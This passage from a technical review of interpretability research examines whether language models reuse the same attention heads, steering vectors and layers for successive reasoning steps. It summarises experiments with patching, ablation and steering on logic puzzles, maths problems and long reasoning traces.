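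### Small sets of heads for three decisions

A more recent study, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), comes closer to isolating the parts of a step. It tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on logic problems that use letters for statements. For example, a problem might state that O and M are true, that O implies U under Rule 2, and that M implies N under Rule 5, then ask whether N is true.

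At each step, the model writes the known facts, chooses one or more of them as premises, and names the rule that applies. Here it should apply Rule 2 to O and write U, then apply Rule 5 to M and write N. Some rules need two premises, so after choosing one, the model must either choose a second or stop.

Nguyen and colleagues focused on three decisions: choosing a premise, stopping, and choosing a rule. They picked these because four of the models assigned relatively low probability to the correct tokens at these points, while most other tokens in the solution were easy to predict. The problems were hard for these models. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right, and Llama-3.1-8B got about 50%.

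#### Moving one decision between runs

To find the heads behind a decision, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed only in what the decision depended on. In one pair, the clean text used the premise I at one step, and Rule 4 was "I implies A", so the next rule number should be 4. The corrupted text used V instead, and Rule 8 was "V implies Q", so the next rule number should be 8.

At the token just before the rule number, the researchers patched the outputs of selected heads from the clean run into the corrupted run, and vice versa. Both times, they supplied the correct text up to that point so that earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

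For each decision, the researchers ranked all heads on one set of problems and tested the top 3% on new ones, which is 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching these heads restored nearly all of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs for choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. Results were similar in the other models. For choosing a rule in Llama, patching the best single head restored more than 30% of the difference on average.

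The heads that read the relevant facts and rules were in earlier layers. Patching the best of them usually had a smaller effect, perhaps because many heads read the same information and can replace one another.

The sets of heads for the three decisions partly overlapped. In Llama, head 24 of layer 17 helped choose both premises and rules, while other heads were important for only one decision.

The depth of the heads did not follow the order in which the model writes its decisions. The model writes the premise first, but the leading heads in Llama were in layers 13 and 14 for stopping, 17 and 28 for choosing a rule, and 18 and 30 for choosing a premise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the order in depth reflects something intrinsic to the models. The two orders need not match, because the model makes each decision in a separate forward pass through all the layers.

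#### Do the same heads serve every step?

Nguyen and colleagues did not report results separately for the first, second and third steps. Their test of the heads for choosing a rule still provides some evidence that the model reuses those heads across steps, because they picked a step at random from each solution. If each step used its own heads, one fixed set of 30 would probably restore much less of the difference on average. For stopping, however, they always changed the last rule used, so that result provides no evidence about earlier steps.

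They also set small groups of heads to zero throughout the solution. Each group, about 1% of all heads, combined the best heads for making one decision with the best for reading the information needed for that decision. The table shows the percentage of steps the model still got right.

| Heads set to zero | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rule | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
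| Choosing a premise | 25.4 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| Stopping | 1.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 60.5 |
| All three groups | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Removing the heads for choosing a rule did more damage than removing three times as many random heads. The percentage of correct steps is more useful here than final-answer accuracy. If the heads for choosing a rule mattered only late in the solution, the early steps would still be correct and the percentage would stay well above zero. It was near zero for three of the models, which makes that unlikely for them.

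The heads could still matter mainly at the first step, because a mistake there can cause mistakes in later steps. The patching results make this less likely, since they come from steps throughout the solution and from text without mistakes. Together, the two experiments support the view that the same heads are reused to choose rules. To settle the question, the researchers would need to remove the heads at a single step, correct any mistakes in the text, and measure the next step.

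With all three groups of heads zeroed, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B still followed the right format in every logic problem made of letters, so the effect of zeroing was not simply a loss of formatting. In one puzzle about invented creatures, Phi-4 applied the wrong rule to conclude that Rex was a numpus, then correctly added "numpus" to its list of known facts. It could still copy its conclusion after losing the ability to choose a rule, so the two abilities do not depend on exactly the same heads.

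Qwen3-4B is an exception. It kept the format in only 8.8% of the letter problems, so its heads may also support writing the steps. Removing all three groups also cost every model some accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the heads as important for deduction but not exclusive to it.

The models used largely the same heads when they wrote in ordinary sentences instead of symbols. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, mostly 80–100% of the top heads for choosing premises and rules stayed the same. But the sentences kept the same sequence of known facts, premise, rule and conclusion, so this tests a change of wording more than of procedure. The researchers also looked for heads that control the overall order of the search, such as whether the model finishes one line of inference before starting another. Those heads had weaker effects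 and varied more between models and formats.

Attention maps also suggest that some heads recur from step to step. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) examined the last layer of Qwen3-8B as the model solved a problem in which every step ends by rewriting the list of known facts. One head copied a new fact, such as "Gary is round", into that list. Another spread information from new facts to many later tokens, and a third attended mostly to the current token. The attention map alone isn't enough to tell whether the copying head does the same job whenever the list grows or responds to any repeated phrase.

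### Operations that can be triggered with a vector

A model might also reuse an operation without always relying on the same few heads. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for small operations they call algorithmic primitives, such as computing a distance or checking a result. They studied Phi-4, Llama-3-8B, and a version of Phi-4 trained further for reasoning.

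One of their tasks was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city. The researchers took the residual vector of each token at layer 17 of Phi-4 and grouped them into 50 clusters by similarity. They read the surrounding text to infer what each cluster represented. One was active when the model moved to the nearest unvisited city, and another when it checked its work. In the second half of one response, the model repeatedly passed through the same groups of clusters.

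Clusters like these may partly reflect which words the model is writing. To test whether they correspond to operations, the researchers made a vector for each cluster by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens. They then added the vector to the residual stream as the model worked:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original vector at a layer, $v$ is the cluster's vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows how three of these vectors changed Phi-4's behaviour compared with its normal responses.

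| Vector added | Share of nearest-city routes | Routes generated | Checks written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest city | +56.1% | +72.0% | +104.3% |
| Generate a route | +4.8% | +143.9% | +25.0% |
| Compare and check | +37.9% | +43.6% | +655.4% |

Each of these three vectors affected its matching behaviour more than the other two did, but the vectors also changed other behaviours. The nearest-city vector, for instance, more than doubled the number of checks. Each figure is the largest effect across six layers and all the positive strengths tested, so the typical effect was probably smaller. Subtracting the vector for computing distances made the model less likely to compute a distance, which suggests the vector represents something the model normally uses.

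Lippl and colleagues also moved vectors between tasks. Using a simple exercise, they made one vector for naming the first point on a path and another for naming the last. When they injected each vector into Phi-4 just after it had mentioned a route in a travelling salesperson problem, the model became more likely to name the corresponding city. The vectors came from a different task, so they can't have contained the city's name. Each vector seems to have specified whether to name the first or last point, with the city itself coming from the route.

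Vectors from competition mathematics had a less specific effect. The vectors for spatial reasoning and for planning the final answer made Phi-4 generate more routes, and a higher share of them were nearest-city routes. The reasoning version of Phi-4 also tends to do this, so the vectors may have changed the model's general approach instead of triggering one operation.

These experiments are better evidence for reusable operations than for reusable heads. The researchers chose the 35 heads in advance because those heads help the model do tasks it learns from examples in the prompt. They used the same 35 to make the vectors for every cluster, so the method could not show whether checking and computing distances depend on different heads. They also did not remove the heads at one occurrence of an operation to see whether that occurrence failed.

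### Counting active neurons

The study with the widest range of model sizes gives less detail about individual steps. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared written reasoning with direct answers in six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. They counted a neuron in an MLP as active if its output was above zero, then averaged the count over all the tokens the model generated.

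On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Llama-3.1-70B had about 790,000 active neurons per token when it reasoned in writing and about 820,000 when it answered directly. The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, where written reasoning reduced activity on math problems with open answers but increased it on tasks with a few fixed answers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning narrows the model's processing when there are many possible answers and helps it weigh the options when there are few, but they did not test this by changing the neurons. A count of active neurons also can't show whether two steps repeat the same computation, because each step could activate 790,000 neurons without activating the same ones. The count could also change even if the same neurons did similar work at different strengths.

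Comparing individual neurons could be misleading in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models calculate with many simple detectors, each responding to certain patterns in the numbers, instead of a single procedure. Two additions might activate different neurons because their numbers differ, even if the attention heads did the same job both times.

### Does the model use the steps it writes?

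The final answer may not depend on a head's work, even if the head repeats that work at every written step. In the puzzles about invented creatures, some heads took answers from the model's own text while others took the same answers from the question. A mistake in the text might therefore affect only the first group of heads.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) tests this through the model's behavior. The researchers took a model's correct solutions and changed one step in each, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7. They deleted everything after the change and made the model continue. If the model reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as carried through. The altered step was always the last one before the model continued, so no later step could have used the correct version.

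The table gives the share of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
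| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on tasks that were harder for them. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on reasoning, followed it less often overall, and the tasks did not fall in the same order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes this partly to the model checking its work and partly to a filter that kept only its longer solutions.

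The three datasets also differ in format, and the researchers had changed numbers only in GSM8K. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they made the same kinds of numerical changes in a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Errors carried through in 64.5% of Gemma's solutions to that task, compared with 3.9% in GSM8K. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

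Some of the difference comes from how the researchers labelled the results. On a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators judged that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with the annotators' figures at 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

Gemma usually recovered from a wrong step in an easy school math problem, whereas the small model that tracked 60 states almost always got the next token wrong when the latest state was wrong. Gemma may have gone back to the numbers in the question and redone the calculation, or it may already have had the correct value in its internal vectors.

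Recovery does not prove that the model had ignored its written reasoning all along, because the model may have compared the altered step with the question, noticed the conflict and corrected it without saying so. The researchers tried to separate silent bypassing from open self-correction by having a model label the solutions, but the share labelled as bypassing ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on which of four versions of the instructions that model received.

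A probe on Gemma's residual vectors predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether an error would carry through. Adding the corresponding direction to the vectors did not change the outcome, and even a combination of eight directions corrected only 14 of 57 solutions in which the error had carried through. The vectors therefore contain signs of whether the model will follow the wrong step, but these directions don't reliably control whether it does.

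The experiment did not track individual heads. If parallel routes explain the results, heads that attend to the question should have more influence on easy problems, and heads that attend to the written steps should have more influence on hard ones. A researcher could check this by altering a step and then blocking each group of heads in turn.

The written words may matter even less in some cases. Pan and colleagues describe models that solved complex tasks while writing only dots. Each dot gives the model another forward pass but contains no intermediate results, so a head could repeat the same operation from token to token without any trace in the text.

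## Do long reasoning traces show recurring phases?

Every step in the logic puzzles had the same parts in the same order, but a model trained to reason at length may plan, calculate, check its result and start again, in any order, over thousands of tokens. Researchers have therefore searched long reasoning traces for recurring attention patterns. They have found several, mostly in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but have rarely tested whether the same computation recurs with the pattern.

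### Heads that return to a few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues looked for attention heads that keep attending to the same few sentences long after the model has written them. They used a distilled model, a smaller one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. They picked ten math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

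For each head, they started from the average attention $A_{ab}$ that sentence $a$ pays to an earlier sentence $b$. They then averaged over the set $L_b$ of sentences at least four places after $b$:

$$r_b = \frac{1}{|L_b|}\sum_{a \in L_b} A_{ab}.$$

A head that treats all sentences alike gives similar values of $r_b$ throughout the trace, while a selective head gives a few tall spikes. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, a standard statistic that grows when a few values lie far from the rest:

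$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac1n\sum_b (r_b-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_b (r_b-\bar r)^2\right)^2}.$$

Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and a head divides its attention equally among some of them and gives none to the rest. The kurtosis is 1 if the head attends to 50 sentences, about 8 if it attends to ten, and 98 if it attends to only one. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's kurtosis over the traces and called the heads with the highest averages receiver heads.

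Mostly the same heads scored highly on different problems. Scores from one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with scores from the other half. The 16 top heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

In most of the favoured sentences, the model made a plan, expressed doubt or checked its work. Sentences in which it carried out calculations received little of this attention. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The spikes divided the trace into chunks: converting the number to decimal, counting its binary digits, noticing a conflict with an earlier answer, and redoing the conversion.

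These results concern what the heads attend to, and kurtosis does not measure when they do so. A head that attends to the plan at the start of every calculation could get the same score as one that attends to it at irregular moments. The correlation of 0.67 is also between different problems, not between successive steps of one problem. Receiver heads are consistently selective, but it is unclear whether they act at the same point in each step.

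### What happened when receiver heads were removed

To test whether the model's accuracy depends on these receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and ran the model sixteen times on each of 32 problems. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, since receiver heads in this model were more common in late layers. With all 1,920 heads in place, the model was correct 64.1% of the time.

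| Number of heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers left out runs that never reached an answer. But 512 heads are over a quarter of the model's heads, and most of the heads in some late layers, so this group probably includes many that are only mildly selective.

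The researchers suggest that the model may tolerate such large losses because a long trace gives it many chances to correct mistakes. Final accuracy is therefore an even poorer measure of damage to one step in long traces than in short solutions.

### Do other measures pick out the same sentences?

If receiver heads mark the points on which the reasoning turns, changing the sentences they favour should change what follows. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by resampling. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. They used only replacements that differed in meaning from the original, and compared the final answers:

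$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the model keeps the sentence, $A'$ is the answer when it writes a different one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions.

In the base-16 problem, the model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and leading zeros don't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 would miss this effect because the model has not yet done the conversion.

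The two measures of importance therefore rank different sentences highest. Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, while plans and expressions of doubt mattered most with resampling. A calculation can change the answer the model would give at that moment but have little influence on the final answer, because the model would have done the same calculation anyway.

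Resampling and receiver-head scores give similar results for which kinds of sentence matter, but they match only loosely on individual sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score correlated with its effect on later sentences at 0.22 on average, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. When all attention to one sentence at a time was blocked, the size of the change in predictions for later sentences correlated with the receiver-head score at 0.19.

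Blocking attention and resampling both change something during the run, but they also agreed only modestly. Their estimates of how much one sentence affects another correlated at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention leaves out. Still, a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so different measures could produce quite different lists of key sentences.

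### A look back, then an anchor

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claiming a repeating cycle. It describes a two-step "preplan-and-anchor" rhythm. At the start of a phrase, the model attends further back than usual and writes an introductory token. That token, or one soon after it, is an anchor that many later tokens attend to.

Most of their analysis used Qwen3-4B-Base on school math problems. This model had not been trained to reason at length, and its solutions are short. In the example the researchers plot, it works out in two steps that Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 23. Any rhythm found here therefore exists before a model learns to write long traces, and has yet to be confirmed in them.

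#### Measuring the two beats

The researchers first calculated how far back each head attends on average. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest distances local and the 30% with the longest distances global, and averaged the attention maps within each group. From the local map they computed a look-back distance for every token $t$:

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar\alpha^{\,\text{local}}_{t\to s}\,\min(t-s,\,W), \qquad W = 10.$$

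In an invented example, the local heads in the middle of a stock phrase put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on tokens more than ten places back, which count as ten places away. The average distance is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$. If the weights at the start of the next phrase are 0.3 and 0.7, the distance rises to 7.3. Plotted over a whole solution, these distances form a sawtooth that peaks at the start of each phrase and then drops.

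With distance capped at ten tokens, attention to a token 12 places back counts as much as attention to a token 500 places back. A peak therefore shows that the local heads are attending beyond the current phrase, but not that they are retrieving a result from a much earlier step.

The second measure uses the global heads. It is the average attention that token $s$ receives from the set $T_s$ of later tokens:

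$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t \in T_s}\bar\alpha^{\,\text{global}}_{t\to s}.$$

Tokens with high values are the anchors. They were often definitions, intermediate results or points of decision.

#### How regular is the rhythm?

On 70 problems, Li and colleagues compared the observed patterns with what they would expect if the peaks fell at random positions.

| Measurement | Observed | Expected by chance |
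|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token at look-back peaks (entropy) | 0.361 | 0.239 |
| Anchors at a look-back peak or just after one | 52.5% | 36.9% |
| Anchors chosen with receiver heads that the global heads also choose | 60.8% | 22.4% |

The second row is the main evidence for the rhythm. Anchors follow look-back peaks more often than chance would predict, but nearly half of the anchors don't. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40.2% did, against 30.0% expected by chance. The share was also above chance on general questions that required less step-by-step deduction. This result concerns pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a cycle would also require peaks and anchors to keep alternating throughout the solution.

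Grammar could also explain the pattern. Phrases often begin with a word such as "so" or "then", which depends on what came before, and the important noun or number follows soon after. Shuffling the positions of the peaks destroys this order, so the comparison with chance can't show whether the rhythm comes from reasoning or from ordinary prose. Running the same analysis on stories or recipes would help distinguish the two.

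The researchers also tested whether anchors affect the text that follows. They replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices, let the model continue, and compared the new continuation with the original. They measured overlap as the fraction of all content words in the two continuations that appeared in both. The overlap averaged 0.534 after a change to an anchor and 0.631 after a change to a token that received little later attention. Changing the anchor altered the continuation more in 87% of trials.

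Part of that difference could come from the kind of word replaced. Changing a number or a name is likely to alter later sentences whatever role attention plays, while changing a connecting word may leave the meaning intact. The test shows that changing an anchor's wording tends to affect later sentences, but it doesn't show that the global heads carry this effect, because the heads were not altered.

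More practical evidence comes from a training experiment by Li and colleagues. When a model learns from rewards for correct answers, the usual method gives equal credit to every token of a successful solution. The team multiplied the credit by 1.5 for selected tokens. On five math benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base was 39.4 with ordinary training, 39.6 with extra credit for random tokens, and 43.2 with extra credit for anchors and the tokens that introduce them. The score fell to 32.5 when the extra credit went to the tokens that ranked lowest on the team's measures.

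These results make it unlikely that the two measures pick out arbitrary positions. Li and colleagues present the rhythm as a regularity that helps assign credit, not as a complete theory of how models reason.

### Heads that follow the reasoning while the model writes its answer

Reasoning models usually write a long trace before a separate, tidier answer. As the model writes that answer, some heads attend to the trace in order, which looks more like a repeated operation than anything receiver heads do. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of distilled R1 models, call these reasoning-focus heads. They ranked heads by total attention from the answer to the reasoning, but because the trace is long, this measure can favour heads with no real preference for it. The top heads were mostly in the middle layers, where this problem was less severe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, for example,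 they were mostly in layers 8 to 16.

The researchers plotted one such head from each of three models on three problems each. In most of the nine plots, the head attended to the beginning of the trace when the answer began and moved forward through it as the answer progressed. Sometimes its attention followed several parallel paths, which often started or ended near words such as "wait". The researchers suggest that each path follows a different attempt at the solution or a check of it. If so, one head attends simultaneously to corresponding lines in two attempts.

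This movement resembles that of the second head in the parity circuit, whose attention shifts one input to the right at each step. The parity head's movement depends on position alone, but these heads might match wording, because an answer often repeats phrases from the reasoning. They did not overlap much with the top induction heads or with the top heads for retrieving facts from the prompt. This makes simple copying less likely to explain the movement, but the heads could still be matching words in some other way.

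The reasoning-focus head also helped to trace an error. Asked to simplify $4(3r^3+5r-6)-6(2r^3-r^2+4r)$ into the form $Ar^2+Br+C$, the smallest model lost the constant term, $-24$, and wrote "C is 0". At those words, attention averaged over all heads went mostly to nearby text, but the reasoning-focus head attended to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored, with roughly five times the average weight. The model had apparently confused the vanished cubic term with the constant. This is a single case, and nobody tested whether blocking the head would remove the error.

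Zhang and colleagues intervened on the residual stream, using simpler questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides. They copied the vector at the decisive word of the reasoning into the matching position in a run about a hexagon. This recovered up to about half of the difference between the two runs' answers. In later layers, replacing the vector at the reasoning token had less effect, and replacing the one at the token just before the answer had more.

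The change happened roughly in the middle layers, where the reasoning-focus heads are, so these heads could be carrying the information. But patching a whole residual vector tests everything at that position together, so other heads in the same layers could also be carrying it. Ruling them out would require removing a reasoning-focus head while the model writes one line of its answer, then checking that line.

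### Heads that separate straight steps from checking

A model might reuse the same parts for each step while other heads influence what kind of step comes next. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* offers some evidence that some heads do influence the kind of step. The researchers split traces into steps at blank lines and labeled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which usually signals checking, backtracking or a new approach. They labeled all other steps linear.

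They then trained a separate probe on each head's output at the blank line that ends a step. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, probes on some heads predicted the type of step with more than 85% accuracy, while probes at randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance. The most predictive heads were mostly in deeper layers, with some in the middle.

The labels depend on words, so a head could score well without being involved in checking. If it attended to "wait" from the end of the paragraph, its output would reveal the label. The test at random tokens doesn't rule this out, because it changes where the head is measured but not the words in the paragraph.

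Steering the heads with the most accurate probes gives stronger evidence since, as noted earlier, it changes how many non-linear steps the model takes, while steering the worst predictors does little. For each head, the researchers computed its average output $v$ over the non-linear steps, then subtracted a multiple of it from the head's output $x$ at the end of a step:

$$\hat x = x - \alpha v.$$

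A positive $\alpha$ discourages checking and backtracking, and a negative $\alpha$ encourages them. In one example, the model correctly solved a problem in 17 steps when unaltered, 12 with a positive $\alpha$, and 45 with a negative $\alpha$. Over 100 problems, the unaltered model averaged about 23 steps.

The researchers used this to shorten traces by rotating each chosen head's output so that it no longer has a component along $v$. On one set of competition problems, the rotation raised the small model's accuracy from 72.5% to 90% and reduced the average trace from 8,951 to 5,584 tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, accuracy stayed at 44.4% and the trace shrank from 13,709 to 9,488 tokens.

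The method worked best when it changed about 38% of all heads, which is probably too many to form a single switch. Each head may carry a little information about the type of step, or the intervention may discourage a style of writing that many heads contribute to.

These heads recur from step to step and influence whether the model continues or turns back, somewhat like the head in the tree-search model that switched from working backward to working forward. The researchers counted steps and final answers but did not check the result of the next calculation, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model calculates each step in the same way.

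### Where do these heads come from?

Training a model to reason seems partly to strengthen patterns that already exist. The preplan-and-anchor rhythm also appeared in a base model. Bogdan and colleagues ran their traces through a version of the 14-billion-parameter model without the reasoning training. The sentences that receiver heads favoured most got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in that version. They found no such difference for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and call their conclusion tenuous.

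Park and colleagues also report new heads. They compared models before and after post-training, the further training that adapts a general language model to particular kinds of task. For each version, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the model's typical way of responding, and kept the connections with the largest effects. They counted a head as emergent if it was in the resulting circuit only after post-training.

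The results depended on the training method:

| Training method | What happened to the heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from a larger reasoning model | Many new heads joined the circuit, and about two-thirds of the original heads stayed in it |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | About half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most remained |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewards correct answers | Fewer heads appeared, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell |
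| A model that can switch its reasoning on or off | No heads were exclusive to reasoning, and more heads were active with reasoning off |

The layers where reasoning heads developed also varied with the training method and the model. In Qwen models, distillation mainly added heads in early and middle layers, while fine-tuning added them in middle and late layers. In a small Llama model, fine-tuning added them in early and middle layers.

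Setting five to ten emergent heads to zero gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school math competition, fell from 26.6% to 16.6% on one year's problems and from 30.0% to 26.6% on another year's. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of removal raised accuracy on one of these sets from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each set has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems and the smaller drop is one.

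The fine-tuned model was much more sensitive. Removing about ten of its new heads sharply reduced every benchmark score, often almost to zero. This shows that the heads matter to this model, though the scores may have fallen because it could no longer write coherent text. After reinforcement learning, the emergent heads seemed to help with some problems and interfere with others. Halving these heads' strength in the original model lowered AIME accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised accuracy on an easier set from 56% to 63%.

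Park and colleagues can draw only limited conclusions about repetition because of how they found the heads. They contrasted openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with openings the original model would write, such as "To determine". This method finds heads that distinguish the start of a reasoning trace from the start of an ordinary answer. It might miss a head that works the same way at steps 5, 10 and 15, and the heads it finds might have no role after the first sentence.

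### A feature that peaks early and fades

At least one internal signal connected with reasoning seems to be strongest near the start of a response. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between a model asked to reason step by step and the same model asked for a direct answer. They then tracked one such feature in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as the models solved school math problems. The feature peaked early in the response and quickly faded.

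Strengthening the feature can make a model start reasoning in writing. The researchers asked for a direct answer but strengthened the feature at the first generated token only. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 73.3% in the smaller model, close to the 79.3% it reached when told to reason, and from 46.7% to 88.8% in the larger one. Making the change even slightly later had much less effect. In one example, the smaller model's most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$" without the change, while the most likely one with the change was "Let".

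That example also raises the problem of word cues, because "let" is one of the words that activate supposed reasoning features. He et al. tried to rule this out by asking the model to restate the problem using words such as "first" and "therefore", without calculating anything. The feature was less active during these restatements than when they asked for a direct answer. It therefore does not detect step-by-step wording in general, though it might still respond to a narrower set of openings.

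Across 200 problems, the feature's highest natural activation in the first 20 tokens correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether the model had been told to reason, and showed no clear correlation with whether the answer was correct. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign that the model is entering a reasoning mode rather than a measure of how well it reasons.

This counts against the idea that a single "reasoning" signal stays on throughout the trace or returns in full at every step. It is weaker evidence against repeated computation, because a procedure can start with a one-time signal and then repeat a loop. When the researchers strengthened ten features instead of one, the effect shrank more gradually as they delayed the strengthening, which suggests that later reasoning depends on other features. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features throughout the run reduced accuracy on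 school math from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed about the same length.

Lining up responses by token position can also make a recurring signal seem to fade. Suppose a feature fires at the first token of every reasoning step. Step 1 always begins at token 1, so the average over many problems has a full peak there. If step 2 is equally likely to begin at any of 40 later tokens, its peak is spread over those tokens and is only a fortieth as high. He and colleagues lined up responses by token position. Lining them up at the start of each step, or at each "wait", would show whether the feature becomes active again.

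### A recurring pattern is not yet a recurring computation

None of these findings passes all four tests for repeated computation.

| Finding | Does the same component recur? | At matching points? | With the step's content? | Does removal harm that step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | Across problems; not compared between steps | Not measured | Not measured | Only overall accuracy measured |
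| Preplan-and-anchor | Only for averages over large groups of heads | Somewhat more often than chance | Not measured | No heads removed |
| Reasoning-focus heads | Yes, in the few heads plotted | Yes, in the order of the reasoning | They attend to the right place; their output is unknown | No heads removed |
| Heads for checking and backtracking | Yes, at the ends of steps | Yes, but the researchers chose the points | They reflect the type of step | Changes the kind of step that follows |
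| Early reasoning feature | It fades after the opening | Not compared between steps | It doesn't track correctness | Only overall accuracy measured |

The gaps are largest in the third and fourth tests. A head that attends to a planning sentence might be retrieving the plan's next instruction, copying a number, or responding to the start of a new paragraph.

Long traces sometimes contain the matched steps needed for a better test, because reasoning models often repeat work. In the base-16 problem from Bogdan and colleagues, the model calculates the decimal value in sentences 23 to 32 and again in sentences 50 to 58. Nine calculations appear in both passes with the same numbers, including 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 in sentences 24 and 51.

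A researcher could take head outputs from a matching trace about the number 65666, where the same line reads 5 × 4,096 = 20,480. These outputs would be patched in just before the model writes the product. If the same few heads shift the result toward 20,480 in both sentences, they carry the content of that step each time. Repeating the test on other multiplications in the trace would show whether the heads do the same with different numbers.

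The second pass needs one more control, because the model can copy 24,576 from the first. Blocking attention to the first pass would test for this. If the model still gets the product right, it has probably calculated it again. If it gets the product wrong, it was probably relying on the earlier result, and a head active in both sentences may have helped with a multiplication in the first and copied a number in the second.

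## Can successive layers act as successive reasoning steps within one forward pass?

Successive layers can act as successive reasoning steps in a small model trained for a suitable task. Pretrained models seem to do something similar when a question needs two facts, but the evidence is weaker for longer chains. In most of these experiments the model has to answer without writing intermediate steps, so any steps must happen across its layers. Each component runs only once per forward pass, so if an operation is repeated, a different component must carry it out each time.

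### Climbing a tree one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. The input lists the tree's edges, then the goal and the root, and the model outputs the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each, the model produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

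The first move is the difficult one, because the model must already have computed which of the root's children leads to the goal. It starts at the goal and works up toward the root, as the path-finding model with two heads does.

Suppose the root is node 2 and the goal, node 14, lies three levels below it, through nodes 9 and 5. The head in layer 1 prepares the ground by copying the start of every edge to the position of its end. It also copies the goal to the final position of the input, where the climb takes place:

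| Layer | What the head finds | Chain at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, 14 | 14 |
| 2 | The edge from 5 to 14 | 14, 5 |
| 3 | The edge from 9 to 5 | 14, 5, 9 |
| 4 | The edge from 2 to 9 | 14, 5, 9, 2 |

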